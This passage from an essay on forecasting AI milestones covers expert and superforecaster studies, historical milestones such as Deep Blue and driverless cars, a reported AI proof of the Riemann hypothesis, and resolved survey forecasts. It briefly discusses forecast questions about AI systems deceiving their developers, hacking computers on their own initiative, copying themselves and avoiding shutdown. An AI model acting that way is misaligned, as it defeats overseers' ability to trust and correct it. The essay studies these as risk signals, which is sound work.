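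| AI does a large share of companies' purchasing | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |

For deadlines in 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative, on average, as the popular questions. A gap that large would be unusual if there were no real difference (p = .025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but with so few questions and raters it could more easily have been chance (p = .10).

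The Turing test bet shows that a question can interest people without being informative. The superforecasters gave AI a 43% chance of winning, so the outcome was uncertain, but a win would have raised their estimates of extinction by only about a tenth. A question about whether AI would be able to make a full-length film to order was even more popular, with 1,023 traders, but it scored 0.00%.

But popular questions are easy to beat. People visit forecasting sites to predict things they find interesting, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the sites aren't trying to maximise this score. A harder test would compare the interview questions with ones the same team wrote in an afternoon, using the formula but no experts. Without that test, we know that aiming for informative questions works better than not aiming for them, but we don't know how much the interviews added. The interviews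 did produce ideas the sites had missed. One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the existing questions and found that only two were already fully or mostly covered.

### How far to trust the scores

The score of 3.55% comes mostly from one of the eight superforecasters. The other seven put the chance that AI would shut many people out of money, voting and so on at 18% on average, and on average they would barely have changed their forecasts if it had. The eighth gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would have responded by raising the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored about 25%, and without it the average would be around 0.5%, below the question about AI deception. The top question also ranks first because of one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers in because, in a group of eight, one unusual person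 may represent a real faction in the wider population. That is reasonable, but it means the ranking could be quite different with another eight people. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

People also didn't always agree with their own earlier scores. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a superforecaster's quick scores and their considered scores two months later was only 0.03. Everyone who gave quick ratings scored the question about deep-learning revenue at zero, but it later came second among the 2030 questions. Scores for later deadlines were much more stable overall, though this seems to be largely because one question scored far above the others both times. The quick round was also meant to narrow down the questions for closer study, but it eliminated the one that eventually scored highest.

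A more basic problem is that the score measures how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody knows how well people can predict that. The superforecasters often struggled at first to give mutually consistent answers. Even a forecaster whose answers are consistent may expect to triple an estimate after some event and then not do so.

The interviews may also have reinforced the experts' tendency to choose dramatic, unlikely events. The interviewers asked which event would raise the risk most but didn't routinely ask how likely it was, which they later regretted. They could easily fix this by asking for both numbers and calculating the score before moving on. The researchers also suspect that setting a minimum probability of 10% may have led experts to choose events near that figure, when more likely ones might have been more informative.

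This process took a lot of work. The experts were happy to talk for an hour but much less keen to rate questions. To save the experts' time, the researchers had colleagues guess their ratings, but this failed for the 2030 questions. The experts ranked a question about AI doing companies' purchasing second, though the colleagues and the superforecasters had both placed it in the bottom half. For future projects, McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and only one or two finished questions from each interview.

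### Checking the questions against events

Some of the 75 questions are already due or close to settled, so we can see how well the written criteria captured what the experts meant.

One expert's warning sign for 2026 was AI systems helping to develop AI systems. In the ordinary sense this has already happened, since AI now writes much of the code at the leading AI companies. But the written question resolves yes only if two of three conditions are met: three review articles written solely by AI appear in journals from the upper half by impact; three commercial apps are written solely by AI; and in a survey, more than 70% of the researchers behind top mechanical engineering papers say they couldn't do their current research without AI. None of these conditions is about AI development. The apps probably exist, but reputable journals expect human authors and somebody would have to run the survey,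 so the question could easily resolve no even though the expert was right.

The deception question has the opposite fault. The expert had imagined an AI system doing something bad after its release and an investigation showing that it wasn't a mistake. But the criteria can also be met if a top AI company publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. Companies have since published such findings from their own safety tests, so the answer is very probably yes, even without a harmful incident. The superforecasters had said that a yes would, on average, more than triple their estimates of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again once the 2030 questions resolve, but for this question they could do so now to see whether participants update as they said they would.

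The power-seeking question is harder to judge. It is met only if developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it has, for instance, hacked a computer on its own initiative. A company that stops a test, tightens its security and starts again has arguably done neither. Written criteria evidently still leave room for judgement, but they let others see that judgement and argue about it, which the canaries' definitions don't.

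### Two camps look for a shared test

It is harder to find events that would bring opponents closer together than events that would change one person's forecast. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events through an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reported the results, as did a later journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

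Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were experts on the subject, recruited through the project's funder and the effective altruism community, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median forecast went from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

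The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment and whether research on it was succeeding, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group found it very informative to ask about near-term economic effects or many of the AI capabilities that people usually discuss.

The best shared milestone was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments for AI risk but said a real demonstration would move them. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without one. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that for a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points,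 or 5%. The wording caused difficulty here too, as a commenter on the institute's announcement couldn't tell whether the AI only had to restart copies of itself that someone had switched off or had to break into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder.

This disappointing result is partly due to the limit on how far a likely event can raise a forecast. If an event would raise a sceptic's forecast from 0.12% to 20%, the sceptic must now consider that event at most 0.6% likely. So a committed sceptic is almost sure that any milestone that could change their mind will never happen, and its expected effect is small. The institute suggests keeping a separate list of such "red and green flags", events that would greatly change one side's forecast however unlikely they are. This seems right, since a list ranked only by expected information would tend to leave them out.

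The groups also agreed about much of what milestones usually track. Each gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups expect AI to break benchmark records, so a new record can hardly settle their disagreement.

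Opponents can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In the conditional trees study, the experts said they would raise their estimates of extinction risk by about half if no AI was both highly capable and aligned by 2070, while the superforecasters said they would lower theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have taken this outcome to mean that nobody had built such powerful AI. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by asking first whether highly capable AI exists and, only if it does, whether it is aligned.

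The two studies don't show that experts in general look for different signs from superforecasters. Nearly all the experts were worried and nearly all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the differences could come from professional training, forecasting skill or how large each person thought the risk was to begin with. Interviewing more worried superforecasters and sceptical experts would help to separate these explanations.

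### Later uses, and questions written by machines

In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues put four of their most informative questions on public forecasting sites to see whether a larger crowd would rate them as highly, but few people took part. By October, only twelve people had made a forecast on Metaculus's version of the power-seeking question. Trading on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on how each milestone would change the risk of near-extinction, still looked negligible in May 2026. McCaslin and colleagues had suspected that long, technical questions would be less fun to answer. Such questions may still be useful to an organisation that pays forecasters, but it can't count on getting free forecasts from public sites.

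They had also suggested that language models could take over some of the expensive work. The 2026 CruxBench study by Dai and colleagues tested part of this idea by having AI models write the intermediate questions without expert interviews. It also used actual movements in market prices instead of people's predictions about their own updates. The best model's questions were somewhat informative, but only on short-term subjects that people were already betting on.

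Language models may also help with disagreements. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues had them organise the information, structure the debate and propose experiments for psychologists on opposing sides. Psychologists can get an answer from an experiment within months, but most participants in the AI risk project will have to wait until 2030 to learn which side's short-term forecasts were better. The institute leaves open how much that result should count towards either side's forecast for 2100.

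## Past cases: milestones that were reached, and what followed

Most of the milestones in those interviews have not been reached yet. For older milestones, enough time has passed to compare what forecasters expected with what happened.

### Chess and the Turing test

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told a meeting of operations researchers that there were now machines that could think, learn and create. He said that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon and a colleague, Allen Newell, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The evidence at the time, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), included a computer that designed small electric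 motors and another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount, that it was irresponsible to talk of machines thinking without carefully stating what that meant.

The chess milestone took forty years to reach. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. In an email exchange the following year (Rapaport and Simon 1998), Simon called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position.

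Newell and Simon were more wrong about what a successful chess machine would show than about when it would arrive. In 1958 they and their colleague Cliff Shaw had written that anyone who built one would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. But Deep Blue could only play chess, examining about 200 million positions a second on chips made for the game. Some researchers thought that projects like this had distracted the field from its original goal, and according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, their frustration popularized the term AGI.

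Forecasters could have predicted this. Around 1980 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had the chess program Belle play against versions of itself that looked fewer moves ahead, and found that each extra step of search made it much stronger. After that, a machine champion depended mostly on faster chips, and would arrive whether or not general intelligence was near. The milestone's likelihood ratio had therefore fallen to roughly 1 more than fifteen years before the match.

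The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Ng recalls in *AGI Progress Report* that IBM promised a system that would cut the time needed to answer very difficult problems all over the world. IBM then tried to sell Watson to hospitals, with little success, and agreed in 2022 to sell much of its health business.

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would imitate a person so well that, after five minutes of typed questions, an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of telling the computer from the person. Turing also thought that by then one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a version of this test with 284 people. The questioner typed to a person and a machine at the same time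 for five minutes, then had to say which was the person.

| Machine | How often the questioner took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

A perfect imitation would score 50%, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the humans. But it did so only when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that instruction its score halved, although it was the same model with the same knowledge. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns what people type back into questions, did about as well as GPT-4o. The questioners relied heavily on small talk, so the test mainly rewarded sounding like an ordinary person online. (A well-known bet on the test requires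 hours of questioning, which should be harder to pass.)

Passing the Turing test is weak evidence that AI will soon do most intellectual work. It is much better evidence that people can use AI to impersonate strangers online, because an AI passes by convincing a judge in a text conversation that it is human. Turing also predicted that people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This has half come true, since AI companies now sell models with a "thinking" mode but many people still object to the word.

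### Work left over after the milestone

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs soon matched radiologists at spotting particular conditions in test images. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Steve Lohr in the *New York Times*. Hinton told Lohr that his 2016 statement was too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

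Some of the best evidence that AI helps radiologists do their work better and faster comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Software scored each scan for risk, and usually one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the high-risk ones, so a radiologist still looked at every scan. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%.

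The 44% saving is also a limited threat to jobs because reading images is only part of a radiologist's work. In a 2013 study of three hospitals in Vancouver, Dhanoa and colleagues found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks like supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If the figure from breast screening applied to all their image reading, which is a generous assumption, it would save about 16% of their working time. A few years of growth in the number of scans could offset that. Hospitals, insurers and regulators also move slowly, but even immediate adoption would have left most of the job in place.

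On 5 December 2022, researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California, which studies nuclear fusion with lasers, got 3.15 megajoules of energy out of a fuel capsule after their lasers had delivered 2.05 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. This met a definition of ignition that an American scientific panel had set in 1997, and it came ten years later than the laboratory had originally planned. However, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the reaction returned only about 1% of the energy they used.

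By April 2025 the facility's best shot had produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 4. A power plant could use more efficient lasers, since the facility's design dates from the 1990s. If those lasers turned 15% of their electricity into light and the plant turned 40% of its heat into electricity, it would need a gain of about 17 just to power the lasers. It would also have to fire perhaps ten times a second, while the present facility manages at most a few shots a day. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid today. That may disappoint people who took ignition to mean that fusion power was close, but it is consistent with the 2022 forecast by the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, that a power plant was probably a few decades away.

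In 2019 Google researchers reported that they had reached a quantum computing milestone called "quantum supremacy", meaning that a quantum computer had done something no ordinary computer could feasibly do. Their 53-qubit chip took 200 seconds to draw samples from the output of a random quantum circuit, a task they estimated would take a leading supercomputer 10,000 years. The paper, by Arute and colleagues, said that valuable near-term applications were "only one creative algorithm away". IBM replied almost immediately that a supercomputer could do the task in two and a half days. By 2024 a Chinese team using better algorithms and 1,432 graphics processors had done it faster than the quantum chip.

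Google and others have since run harder tests with better chips, and researchers have made real progress in correcting quantum errors, which matters more for building useful machines. But seven years later, quantum computers are still used mainly for research. The researchers chose the 2019 task because it was hard for ordinary computers, and it had almost no practical use. Its best possible use is generating random numbers that a customer can check are truly random.

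### A chain reaction and a driverless race

After some milestones, forecasters' predictions came true. In August 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium might soon be possible and could lead to vast amounts of power and extremely powerful bombs. Physicists disagreed about how likely a chain reaction was. By Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi had earlier that year put the chance at about 10%. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, which produced half a watt of power.

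The first atomic bomb exploded 31 months after Fermi's reactor produced half a watt. That was a much less impressive result than beating Kasparov, but physicists understood that once each fission led on average to at least one more, they could build bigger reactors to make plutonium, the material in that first bomb. The remaining work was enormous, but the American government was already paying for it. The chain reaction was a necessary step toward the plutonium bomb, though not toward the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. A small American reactor produced the first useful amounts of nuclear electricity in 1951, and large plants followed later in the decade.

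Driverless cars arrived much later than forecast. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised races for driverless vehicles to help meet it. In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, six of the eleven finalists completed a course of about sixty miles through traffic on the streets of an abandoned air base. The army fell far short of its goal. Google hired several of the leading competitors, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years.

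In 2023, *Toward Better AI Milestones* could still use driverless cars as its example of a real-world problem where progress kept falling short. Critics have since had to revise their view. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless car project, had already opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by April 2025 it was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

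The race was an early, easier instance of the effect. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, and a team could win with a car that would crash every few thousand miles. A commercial service has to cope with rare events that engineers might not think of, and persuade regulators that it can. The milestone would have been scored a failure after five years and a success after fifteen, and nothing that happened on the course in 2007 could have shown which deadline to choose.

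### Mathematics in late 2026

Simon and Newell's other forecast, about an important theorem, has come true many times. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize, and in October it released some 700 results at once. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude, the company's AI, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and released it on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

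Whether this milestone had been reached was unusually easy to settle, because hardly any other AI milestone has had such good resolution criteria. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after confirming with several independent programs that it was valid and proved the right statement.

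Almost nobody had expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis so soon. A few days earlier, the typical forecast on Metaculus was 2035, and in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

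Some people think the proof is a sign of much bigger changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives Yudkowsky's argument in full. He argues that the methods should work for anything with a definite test, including making better AI. AI's earlier successes might have been on whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it, but people had singled this one out beforehand. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is worrying even though it is well short of the 90% needed for weapons.

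The comparison is useful because it shows that nobody can calculate how much work lies between proving theorems and improving AI. Physicists can calculate how much more work it takes to get from 15% to 90%, and it is surprisingly little because most of the effort goes into the early stages. Williams suggests that the intelligence AI needs for proving theorems might not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

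Another way to play down the proof is to say that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. According to Häggström, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, accepts this but replies that finding far more efficient AI algorithms may then also be easier than everyone thinks. This is a fair warning, but its strength as evidence depends on how similar the two problems are. Many tasks in AI research have a clear score, but testing a new training method may need weeks of expensive computing, while a proof checker needs very little computing to give an answer.

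What people had predicted is also less clear than Yudkowsky implies. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in 2024 that if an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Sutherland helped to check the proof when it came out, using Anthropic's coding tool.) Nick Bostrom also used the hypothesis in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but as an example of a goal that an AI might pursue disastrously. Häggström remembered Scott Alexander using it in a 2019 essay about AI, but found on checking that Alexander had written about another problem. None of these examples includes a date by which the danger should appear.

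Two weeks after the proof, it is too early to judge its wider effects. People who think it is a canary could still say what they expect and by when, for example that AI research will be going several times faster by the end of 2027 than it was before the proof. Prediction markets have already moved on a related problem, P versus NP, which is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In about a week, the chance of someone settling it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. If the Riemann proof was the only news, traders were treating the proof as at least nineteen times as likely if P versus NP will be settled before 2028 as if it won't. Mowshowitz thinks the old price was too low and the new one is an overreaction.

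### Milestones that become targets

In September, before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) to AI companies using famous problems, which they call landmarks, as a benchmark. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new insights and methods, which other mathematicians would then study and simplify until students could learn them. The solution was a proxy for understanding, and they fear that producing solutions faster and faster could damage that understanding.

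This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Bayes' rule shows why. The moderate milestone from the earlier example had a 63% chance of happening if the transition was coming and a 16% chance if it wasn't. If a company spends whatever it takes to reach the milestone for publicity, those chances might rise to 90% and 60%. The likelihood ratio would then drop from 4 to 1.5, and reaching the milestone would raise the forecast from 20% to only 27%, instead of 50%.

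Fermi's team deliberately aimed for a chain reaction, but it was still a useful sign because it was a necessary step. Targeting makes a milestone less reliable when the milestone is only correlated with the transition, because people can then put their effort into the milestone alone, as IBM did when it built chips that could only play chess.

Mathematicians used to be able to solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis only by understanding it, but AI may have found another way. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes a group in Cambridge that spent years trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, only for language models to succeed without any such help. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that because the Riemann proof had passed a computer check, it was very likely to satisfy mathematicians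 too, but that he did not yet understand it, as Golden (2026) reports in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Alpöge, however, describes the proof as full of new ideas and expects others to simplify it greatly. If they do, solving the problem will still have been a good sign of understanding it.

Not everyone accepts that solving problems was only ever a proxy. Gowers, also a Fields medalist, thinks that many mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. M. Levent Doğan, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), adds that universities rewarded mathematicians for output long before AI, by counting papers and citations. Whichever view of mathematics is right, a forecaster should find out how much effort went into reaching a milestone, and whether anyone would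 have made that effort without the publicity.

### First steps and moving goalposts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called the mistake behind many of these disappointments the *first step fallacy*. The fallacy is to treat an early success as a step on a path already known to lead to the goal. Someone who has climbed a hill has no reason to think they will reach the sky by carrying on in the same way. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that AI researchers were making progress towards real intelligence at all, since there might be a serious obstacle they hadn't noticed.

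Suppose a transition needs two independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Its chance is 25%, and completing the first step doubles that to 50%. If it needs ten such steps, its chance is about 0.1%, and completing the first step doubles that to 0.2%. Updating is reasonable in both cases. The fallacy is to forget how many steps may be left, and Simon and Newell had no way to count them. Dreyfus's stronger claim is that the success may not be a step at all, in which case it shouldn't change the forecast. That was roughly right for chess search, but the claim needs an argument in each case, and the hill analogy doesn't provide one.

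Critics tend to change the test after a machine passes it, and their forecasts can also fail. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, made fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer couldn't be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers had robots playing it by the 1980s. Dreyfus had also written dismissively about chess programs, and he lost a game to one in 1967.

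In August 2026 Anthropic published an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed but made significant progress on a related problem, according to Howlett in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) said that month that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three months later. An early failure doesn't prove that a milestone is out of reach, any more than an early success proves that further progress will follow.

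Setting a new test after AI passes an old one isn't always moving the goalposts. When AI models did well at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, some mathematicians replied that research problems were different because they can take years (Scientific American, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*). Their reply was reasonable and set a clear test, which AI then passed. *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (Häggström, 2026) describes a researcher who said, less than a week after the proof, that AI can't be truly creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. That could become a fair test too, if the researcher said who would judge the questions and what a pass would mean.

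De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people understanding, so AI hasn't supplied one. They didn't invent this standard to exclude AI, since philosophers made similar complaints in the 1970s about a computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. But the standard concerns what mathematics is for, so someone can accept it completely without changing their forecast of what AI will be able to do next year.

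Enthusiasts also change their criteria after the fact, usually by extending the deadline. Simon was satisfied that his prediction came true in forty years instead of ten, and Hinton was satisfied that he had the direction right.

### What a handful of cases can't show

These cases don't show that most milestones mislead. They were chosen because they are famous, and a milestone often becomes famous because people argued about it when nothing followed. When the predicted effect does follow, people remember the effect and forget that they once doubted the milestone. Few people now think of the chain reaction as a forecast that came true. Even if nine milestones had been picked at random and three were followed by the predicted change, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

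These cases are also all milestones that somebody reached, or seemed to reach, so they don't show how often a large change comes without its expected milestone. That frequency matters just as much for the likelihood ratio. Gowers's experience suggests that this happens, since computers learned to prove hard theorems without a step that the Cambridge group had thought worth years of work.

The explanations are also less certain than the facts. Several causes fit some cases equally well, and the claims that machines had a narrow route to winning at chess and that radiology had a bottleneck are easier to make in hindsight. Driverless cars were late because of rare events on the road, cautious regulators and overconfident executives, and nobody can rerun the years since 2007 without one of these to see how much it mattered. The causes are more useful as questions to ask about the next milestone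 before anyone reaches it, such as whether a machine could get there by a method people wouldn't use, or what work would remain if it did.

A fairer count would start from a list of forecasts that somebody wrote down in advance and include every one, however dull, whether or not it came true.

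## Resolved forecasts: surveys and tournaments that dated AI milestones

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 people who had published at two leading conferences. On average, they gave AI an even chance of winning the World Series of Poker within about four years, folding laundry as well as a shop worker within about six, and routinely proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within about 43. A task counted as achievable once one of the best-funded laboratories would need less than a year to get a machine to do it, whether or not the laboratory chose to try.

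Levermore (2023) checked the list in February 2023 and judged that AI could do ten of the tasks, compared with the roughly nine implied by the researchers' probabilities. AI had progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Their *Brier score*, the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), was 0.21. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The score got worse when Levermore shifted all the dates earlier or later, which suggests that the researchers had the overall pace about right.

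It is much less clear that the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Someone who expected nine of the 32 and gave every task the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' 0.21. But Levermore usually rounded the researchers' probabilities down, so their unrounded forecasts may have scored somewhat better.

### Two wordings of the endpoint

AI Impacts also asked about the transition itself. It asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. It repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 survey (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on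 the Future of AI*).

| Survey | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates are so far apart, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The occupations group first had to estimate when four particular jobs could be automated and name a job that would be among the last, and thinking about examples may have made them more cautious. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought about companies adopting the machines, despite the instructions. The form of the question matters too. In 2023, researchers who gave a year for a 50% chance of all tasks put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who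 gave probabilities for set years implied 34 years.

A single date from one of these surveys therefore means little, but a change in the answer to the same question can be informative. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the dates for the 32 original tasks moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for all tasks moved earlier by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48. Part of the difference arises because a task that is five years away can't come 13 years closer. But over the previous six years the all-tasks date had hardly moved and the all-occupations date had moved 26 years later, so those two dates don't follow the milestone dates in any regular way.

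The researchers' view of what would happen once machines could do every task hardly changed. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of that point. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people thirty years after that point rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022, and stayed there in 2023.

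### Gold at the Olympiad

These researchers know about AI but have no special record as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought both kinds of expertise together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to persuade one another. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

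| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, though all of them failed the hardest problem. Several got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

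The experts did better on all four questions, but the questions are far from independent, because a general improvement in language models raised all four results. The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI by much less than about 65 to 1, which is what multiplying the ratios together would give if the questions were independent. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

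The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Forecasts of the Olympiad milestone improved as it got closer. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) shows a median forecast of December 2025, made by only 21 forecasters before the result. It is fairly normal for forecasts to improve this way, but a good forecast from 2022 would have given much more warning.

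The institute had hoped these early results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This may be partly because only a few questions about AI had resolved, and accuracy on hydrogen prices or nuclear weapons is weak evidence that someone understands AI. More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

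### A year forecast by enthusiasts

Forecasters who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the end of the year, and 421 people answered. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

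| Question | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
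| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasting the jump on FrontierMath required less foresight than it seems to, because about two-thirds of the participants answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The model had raised the best score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%.

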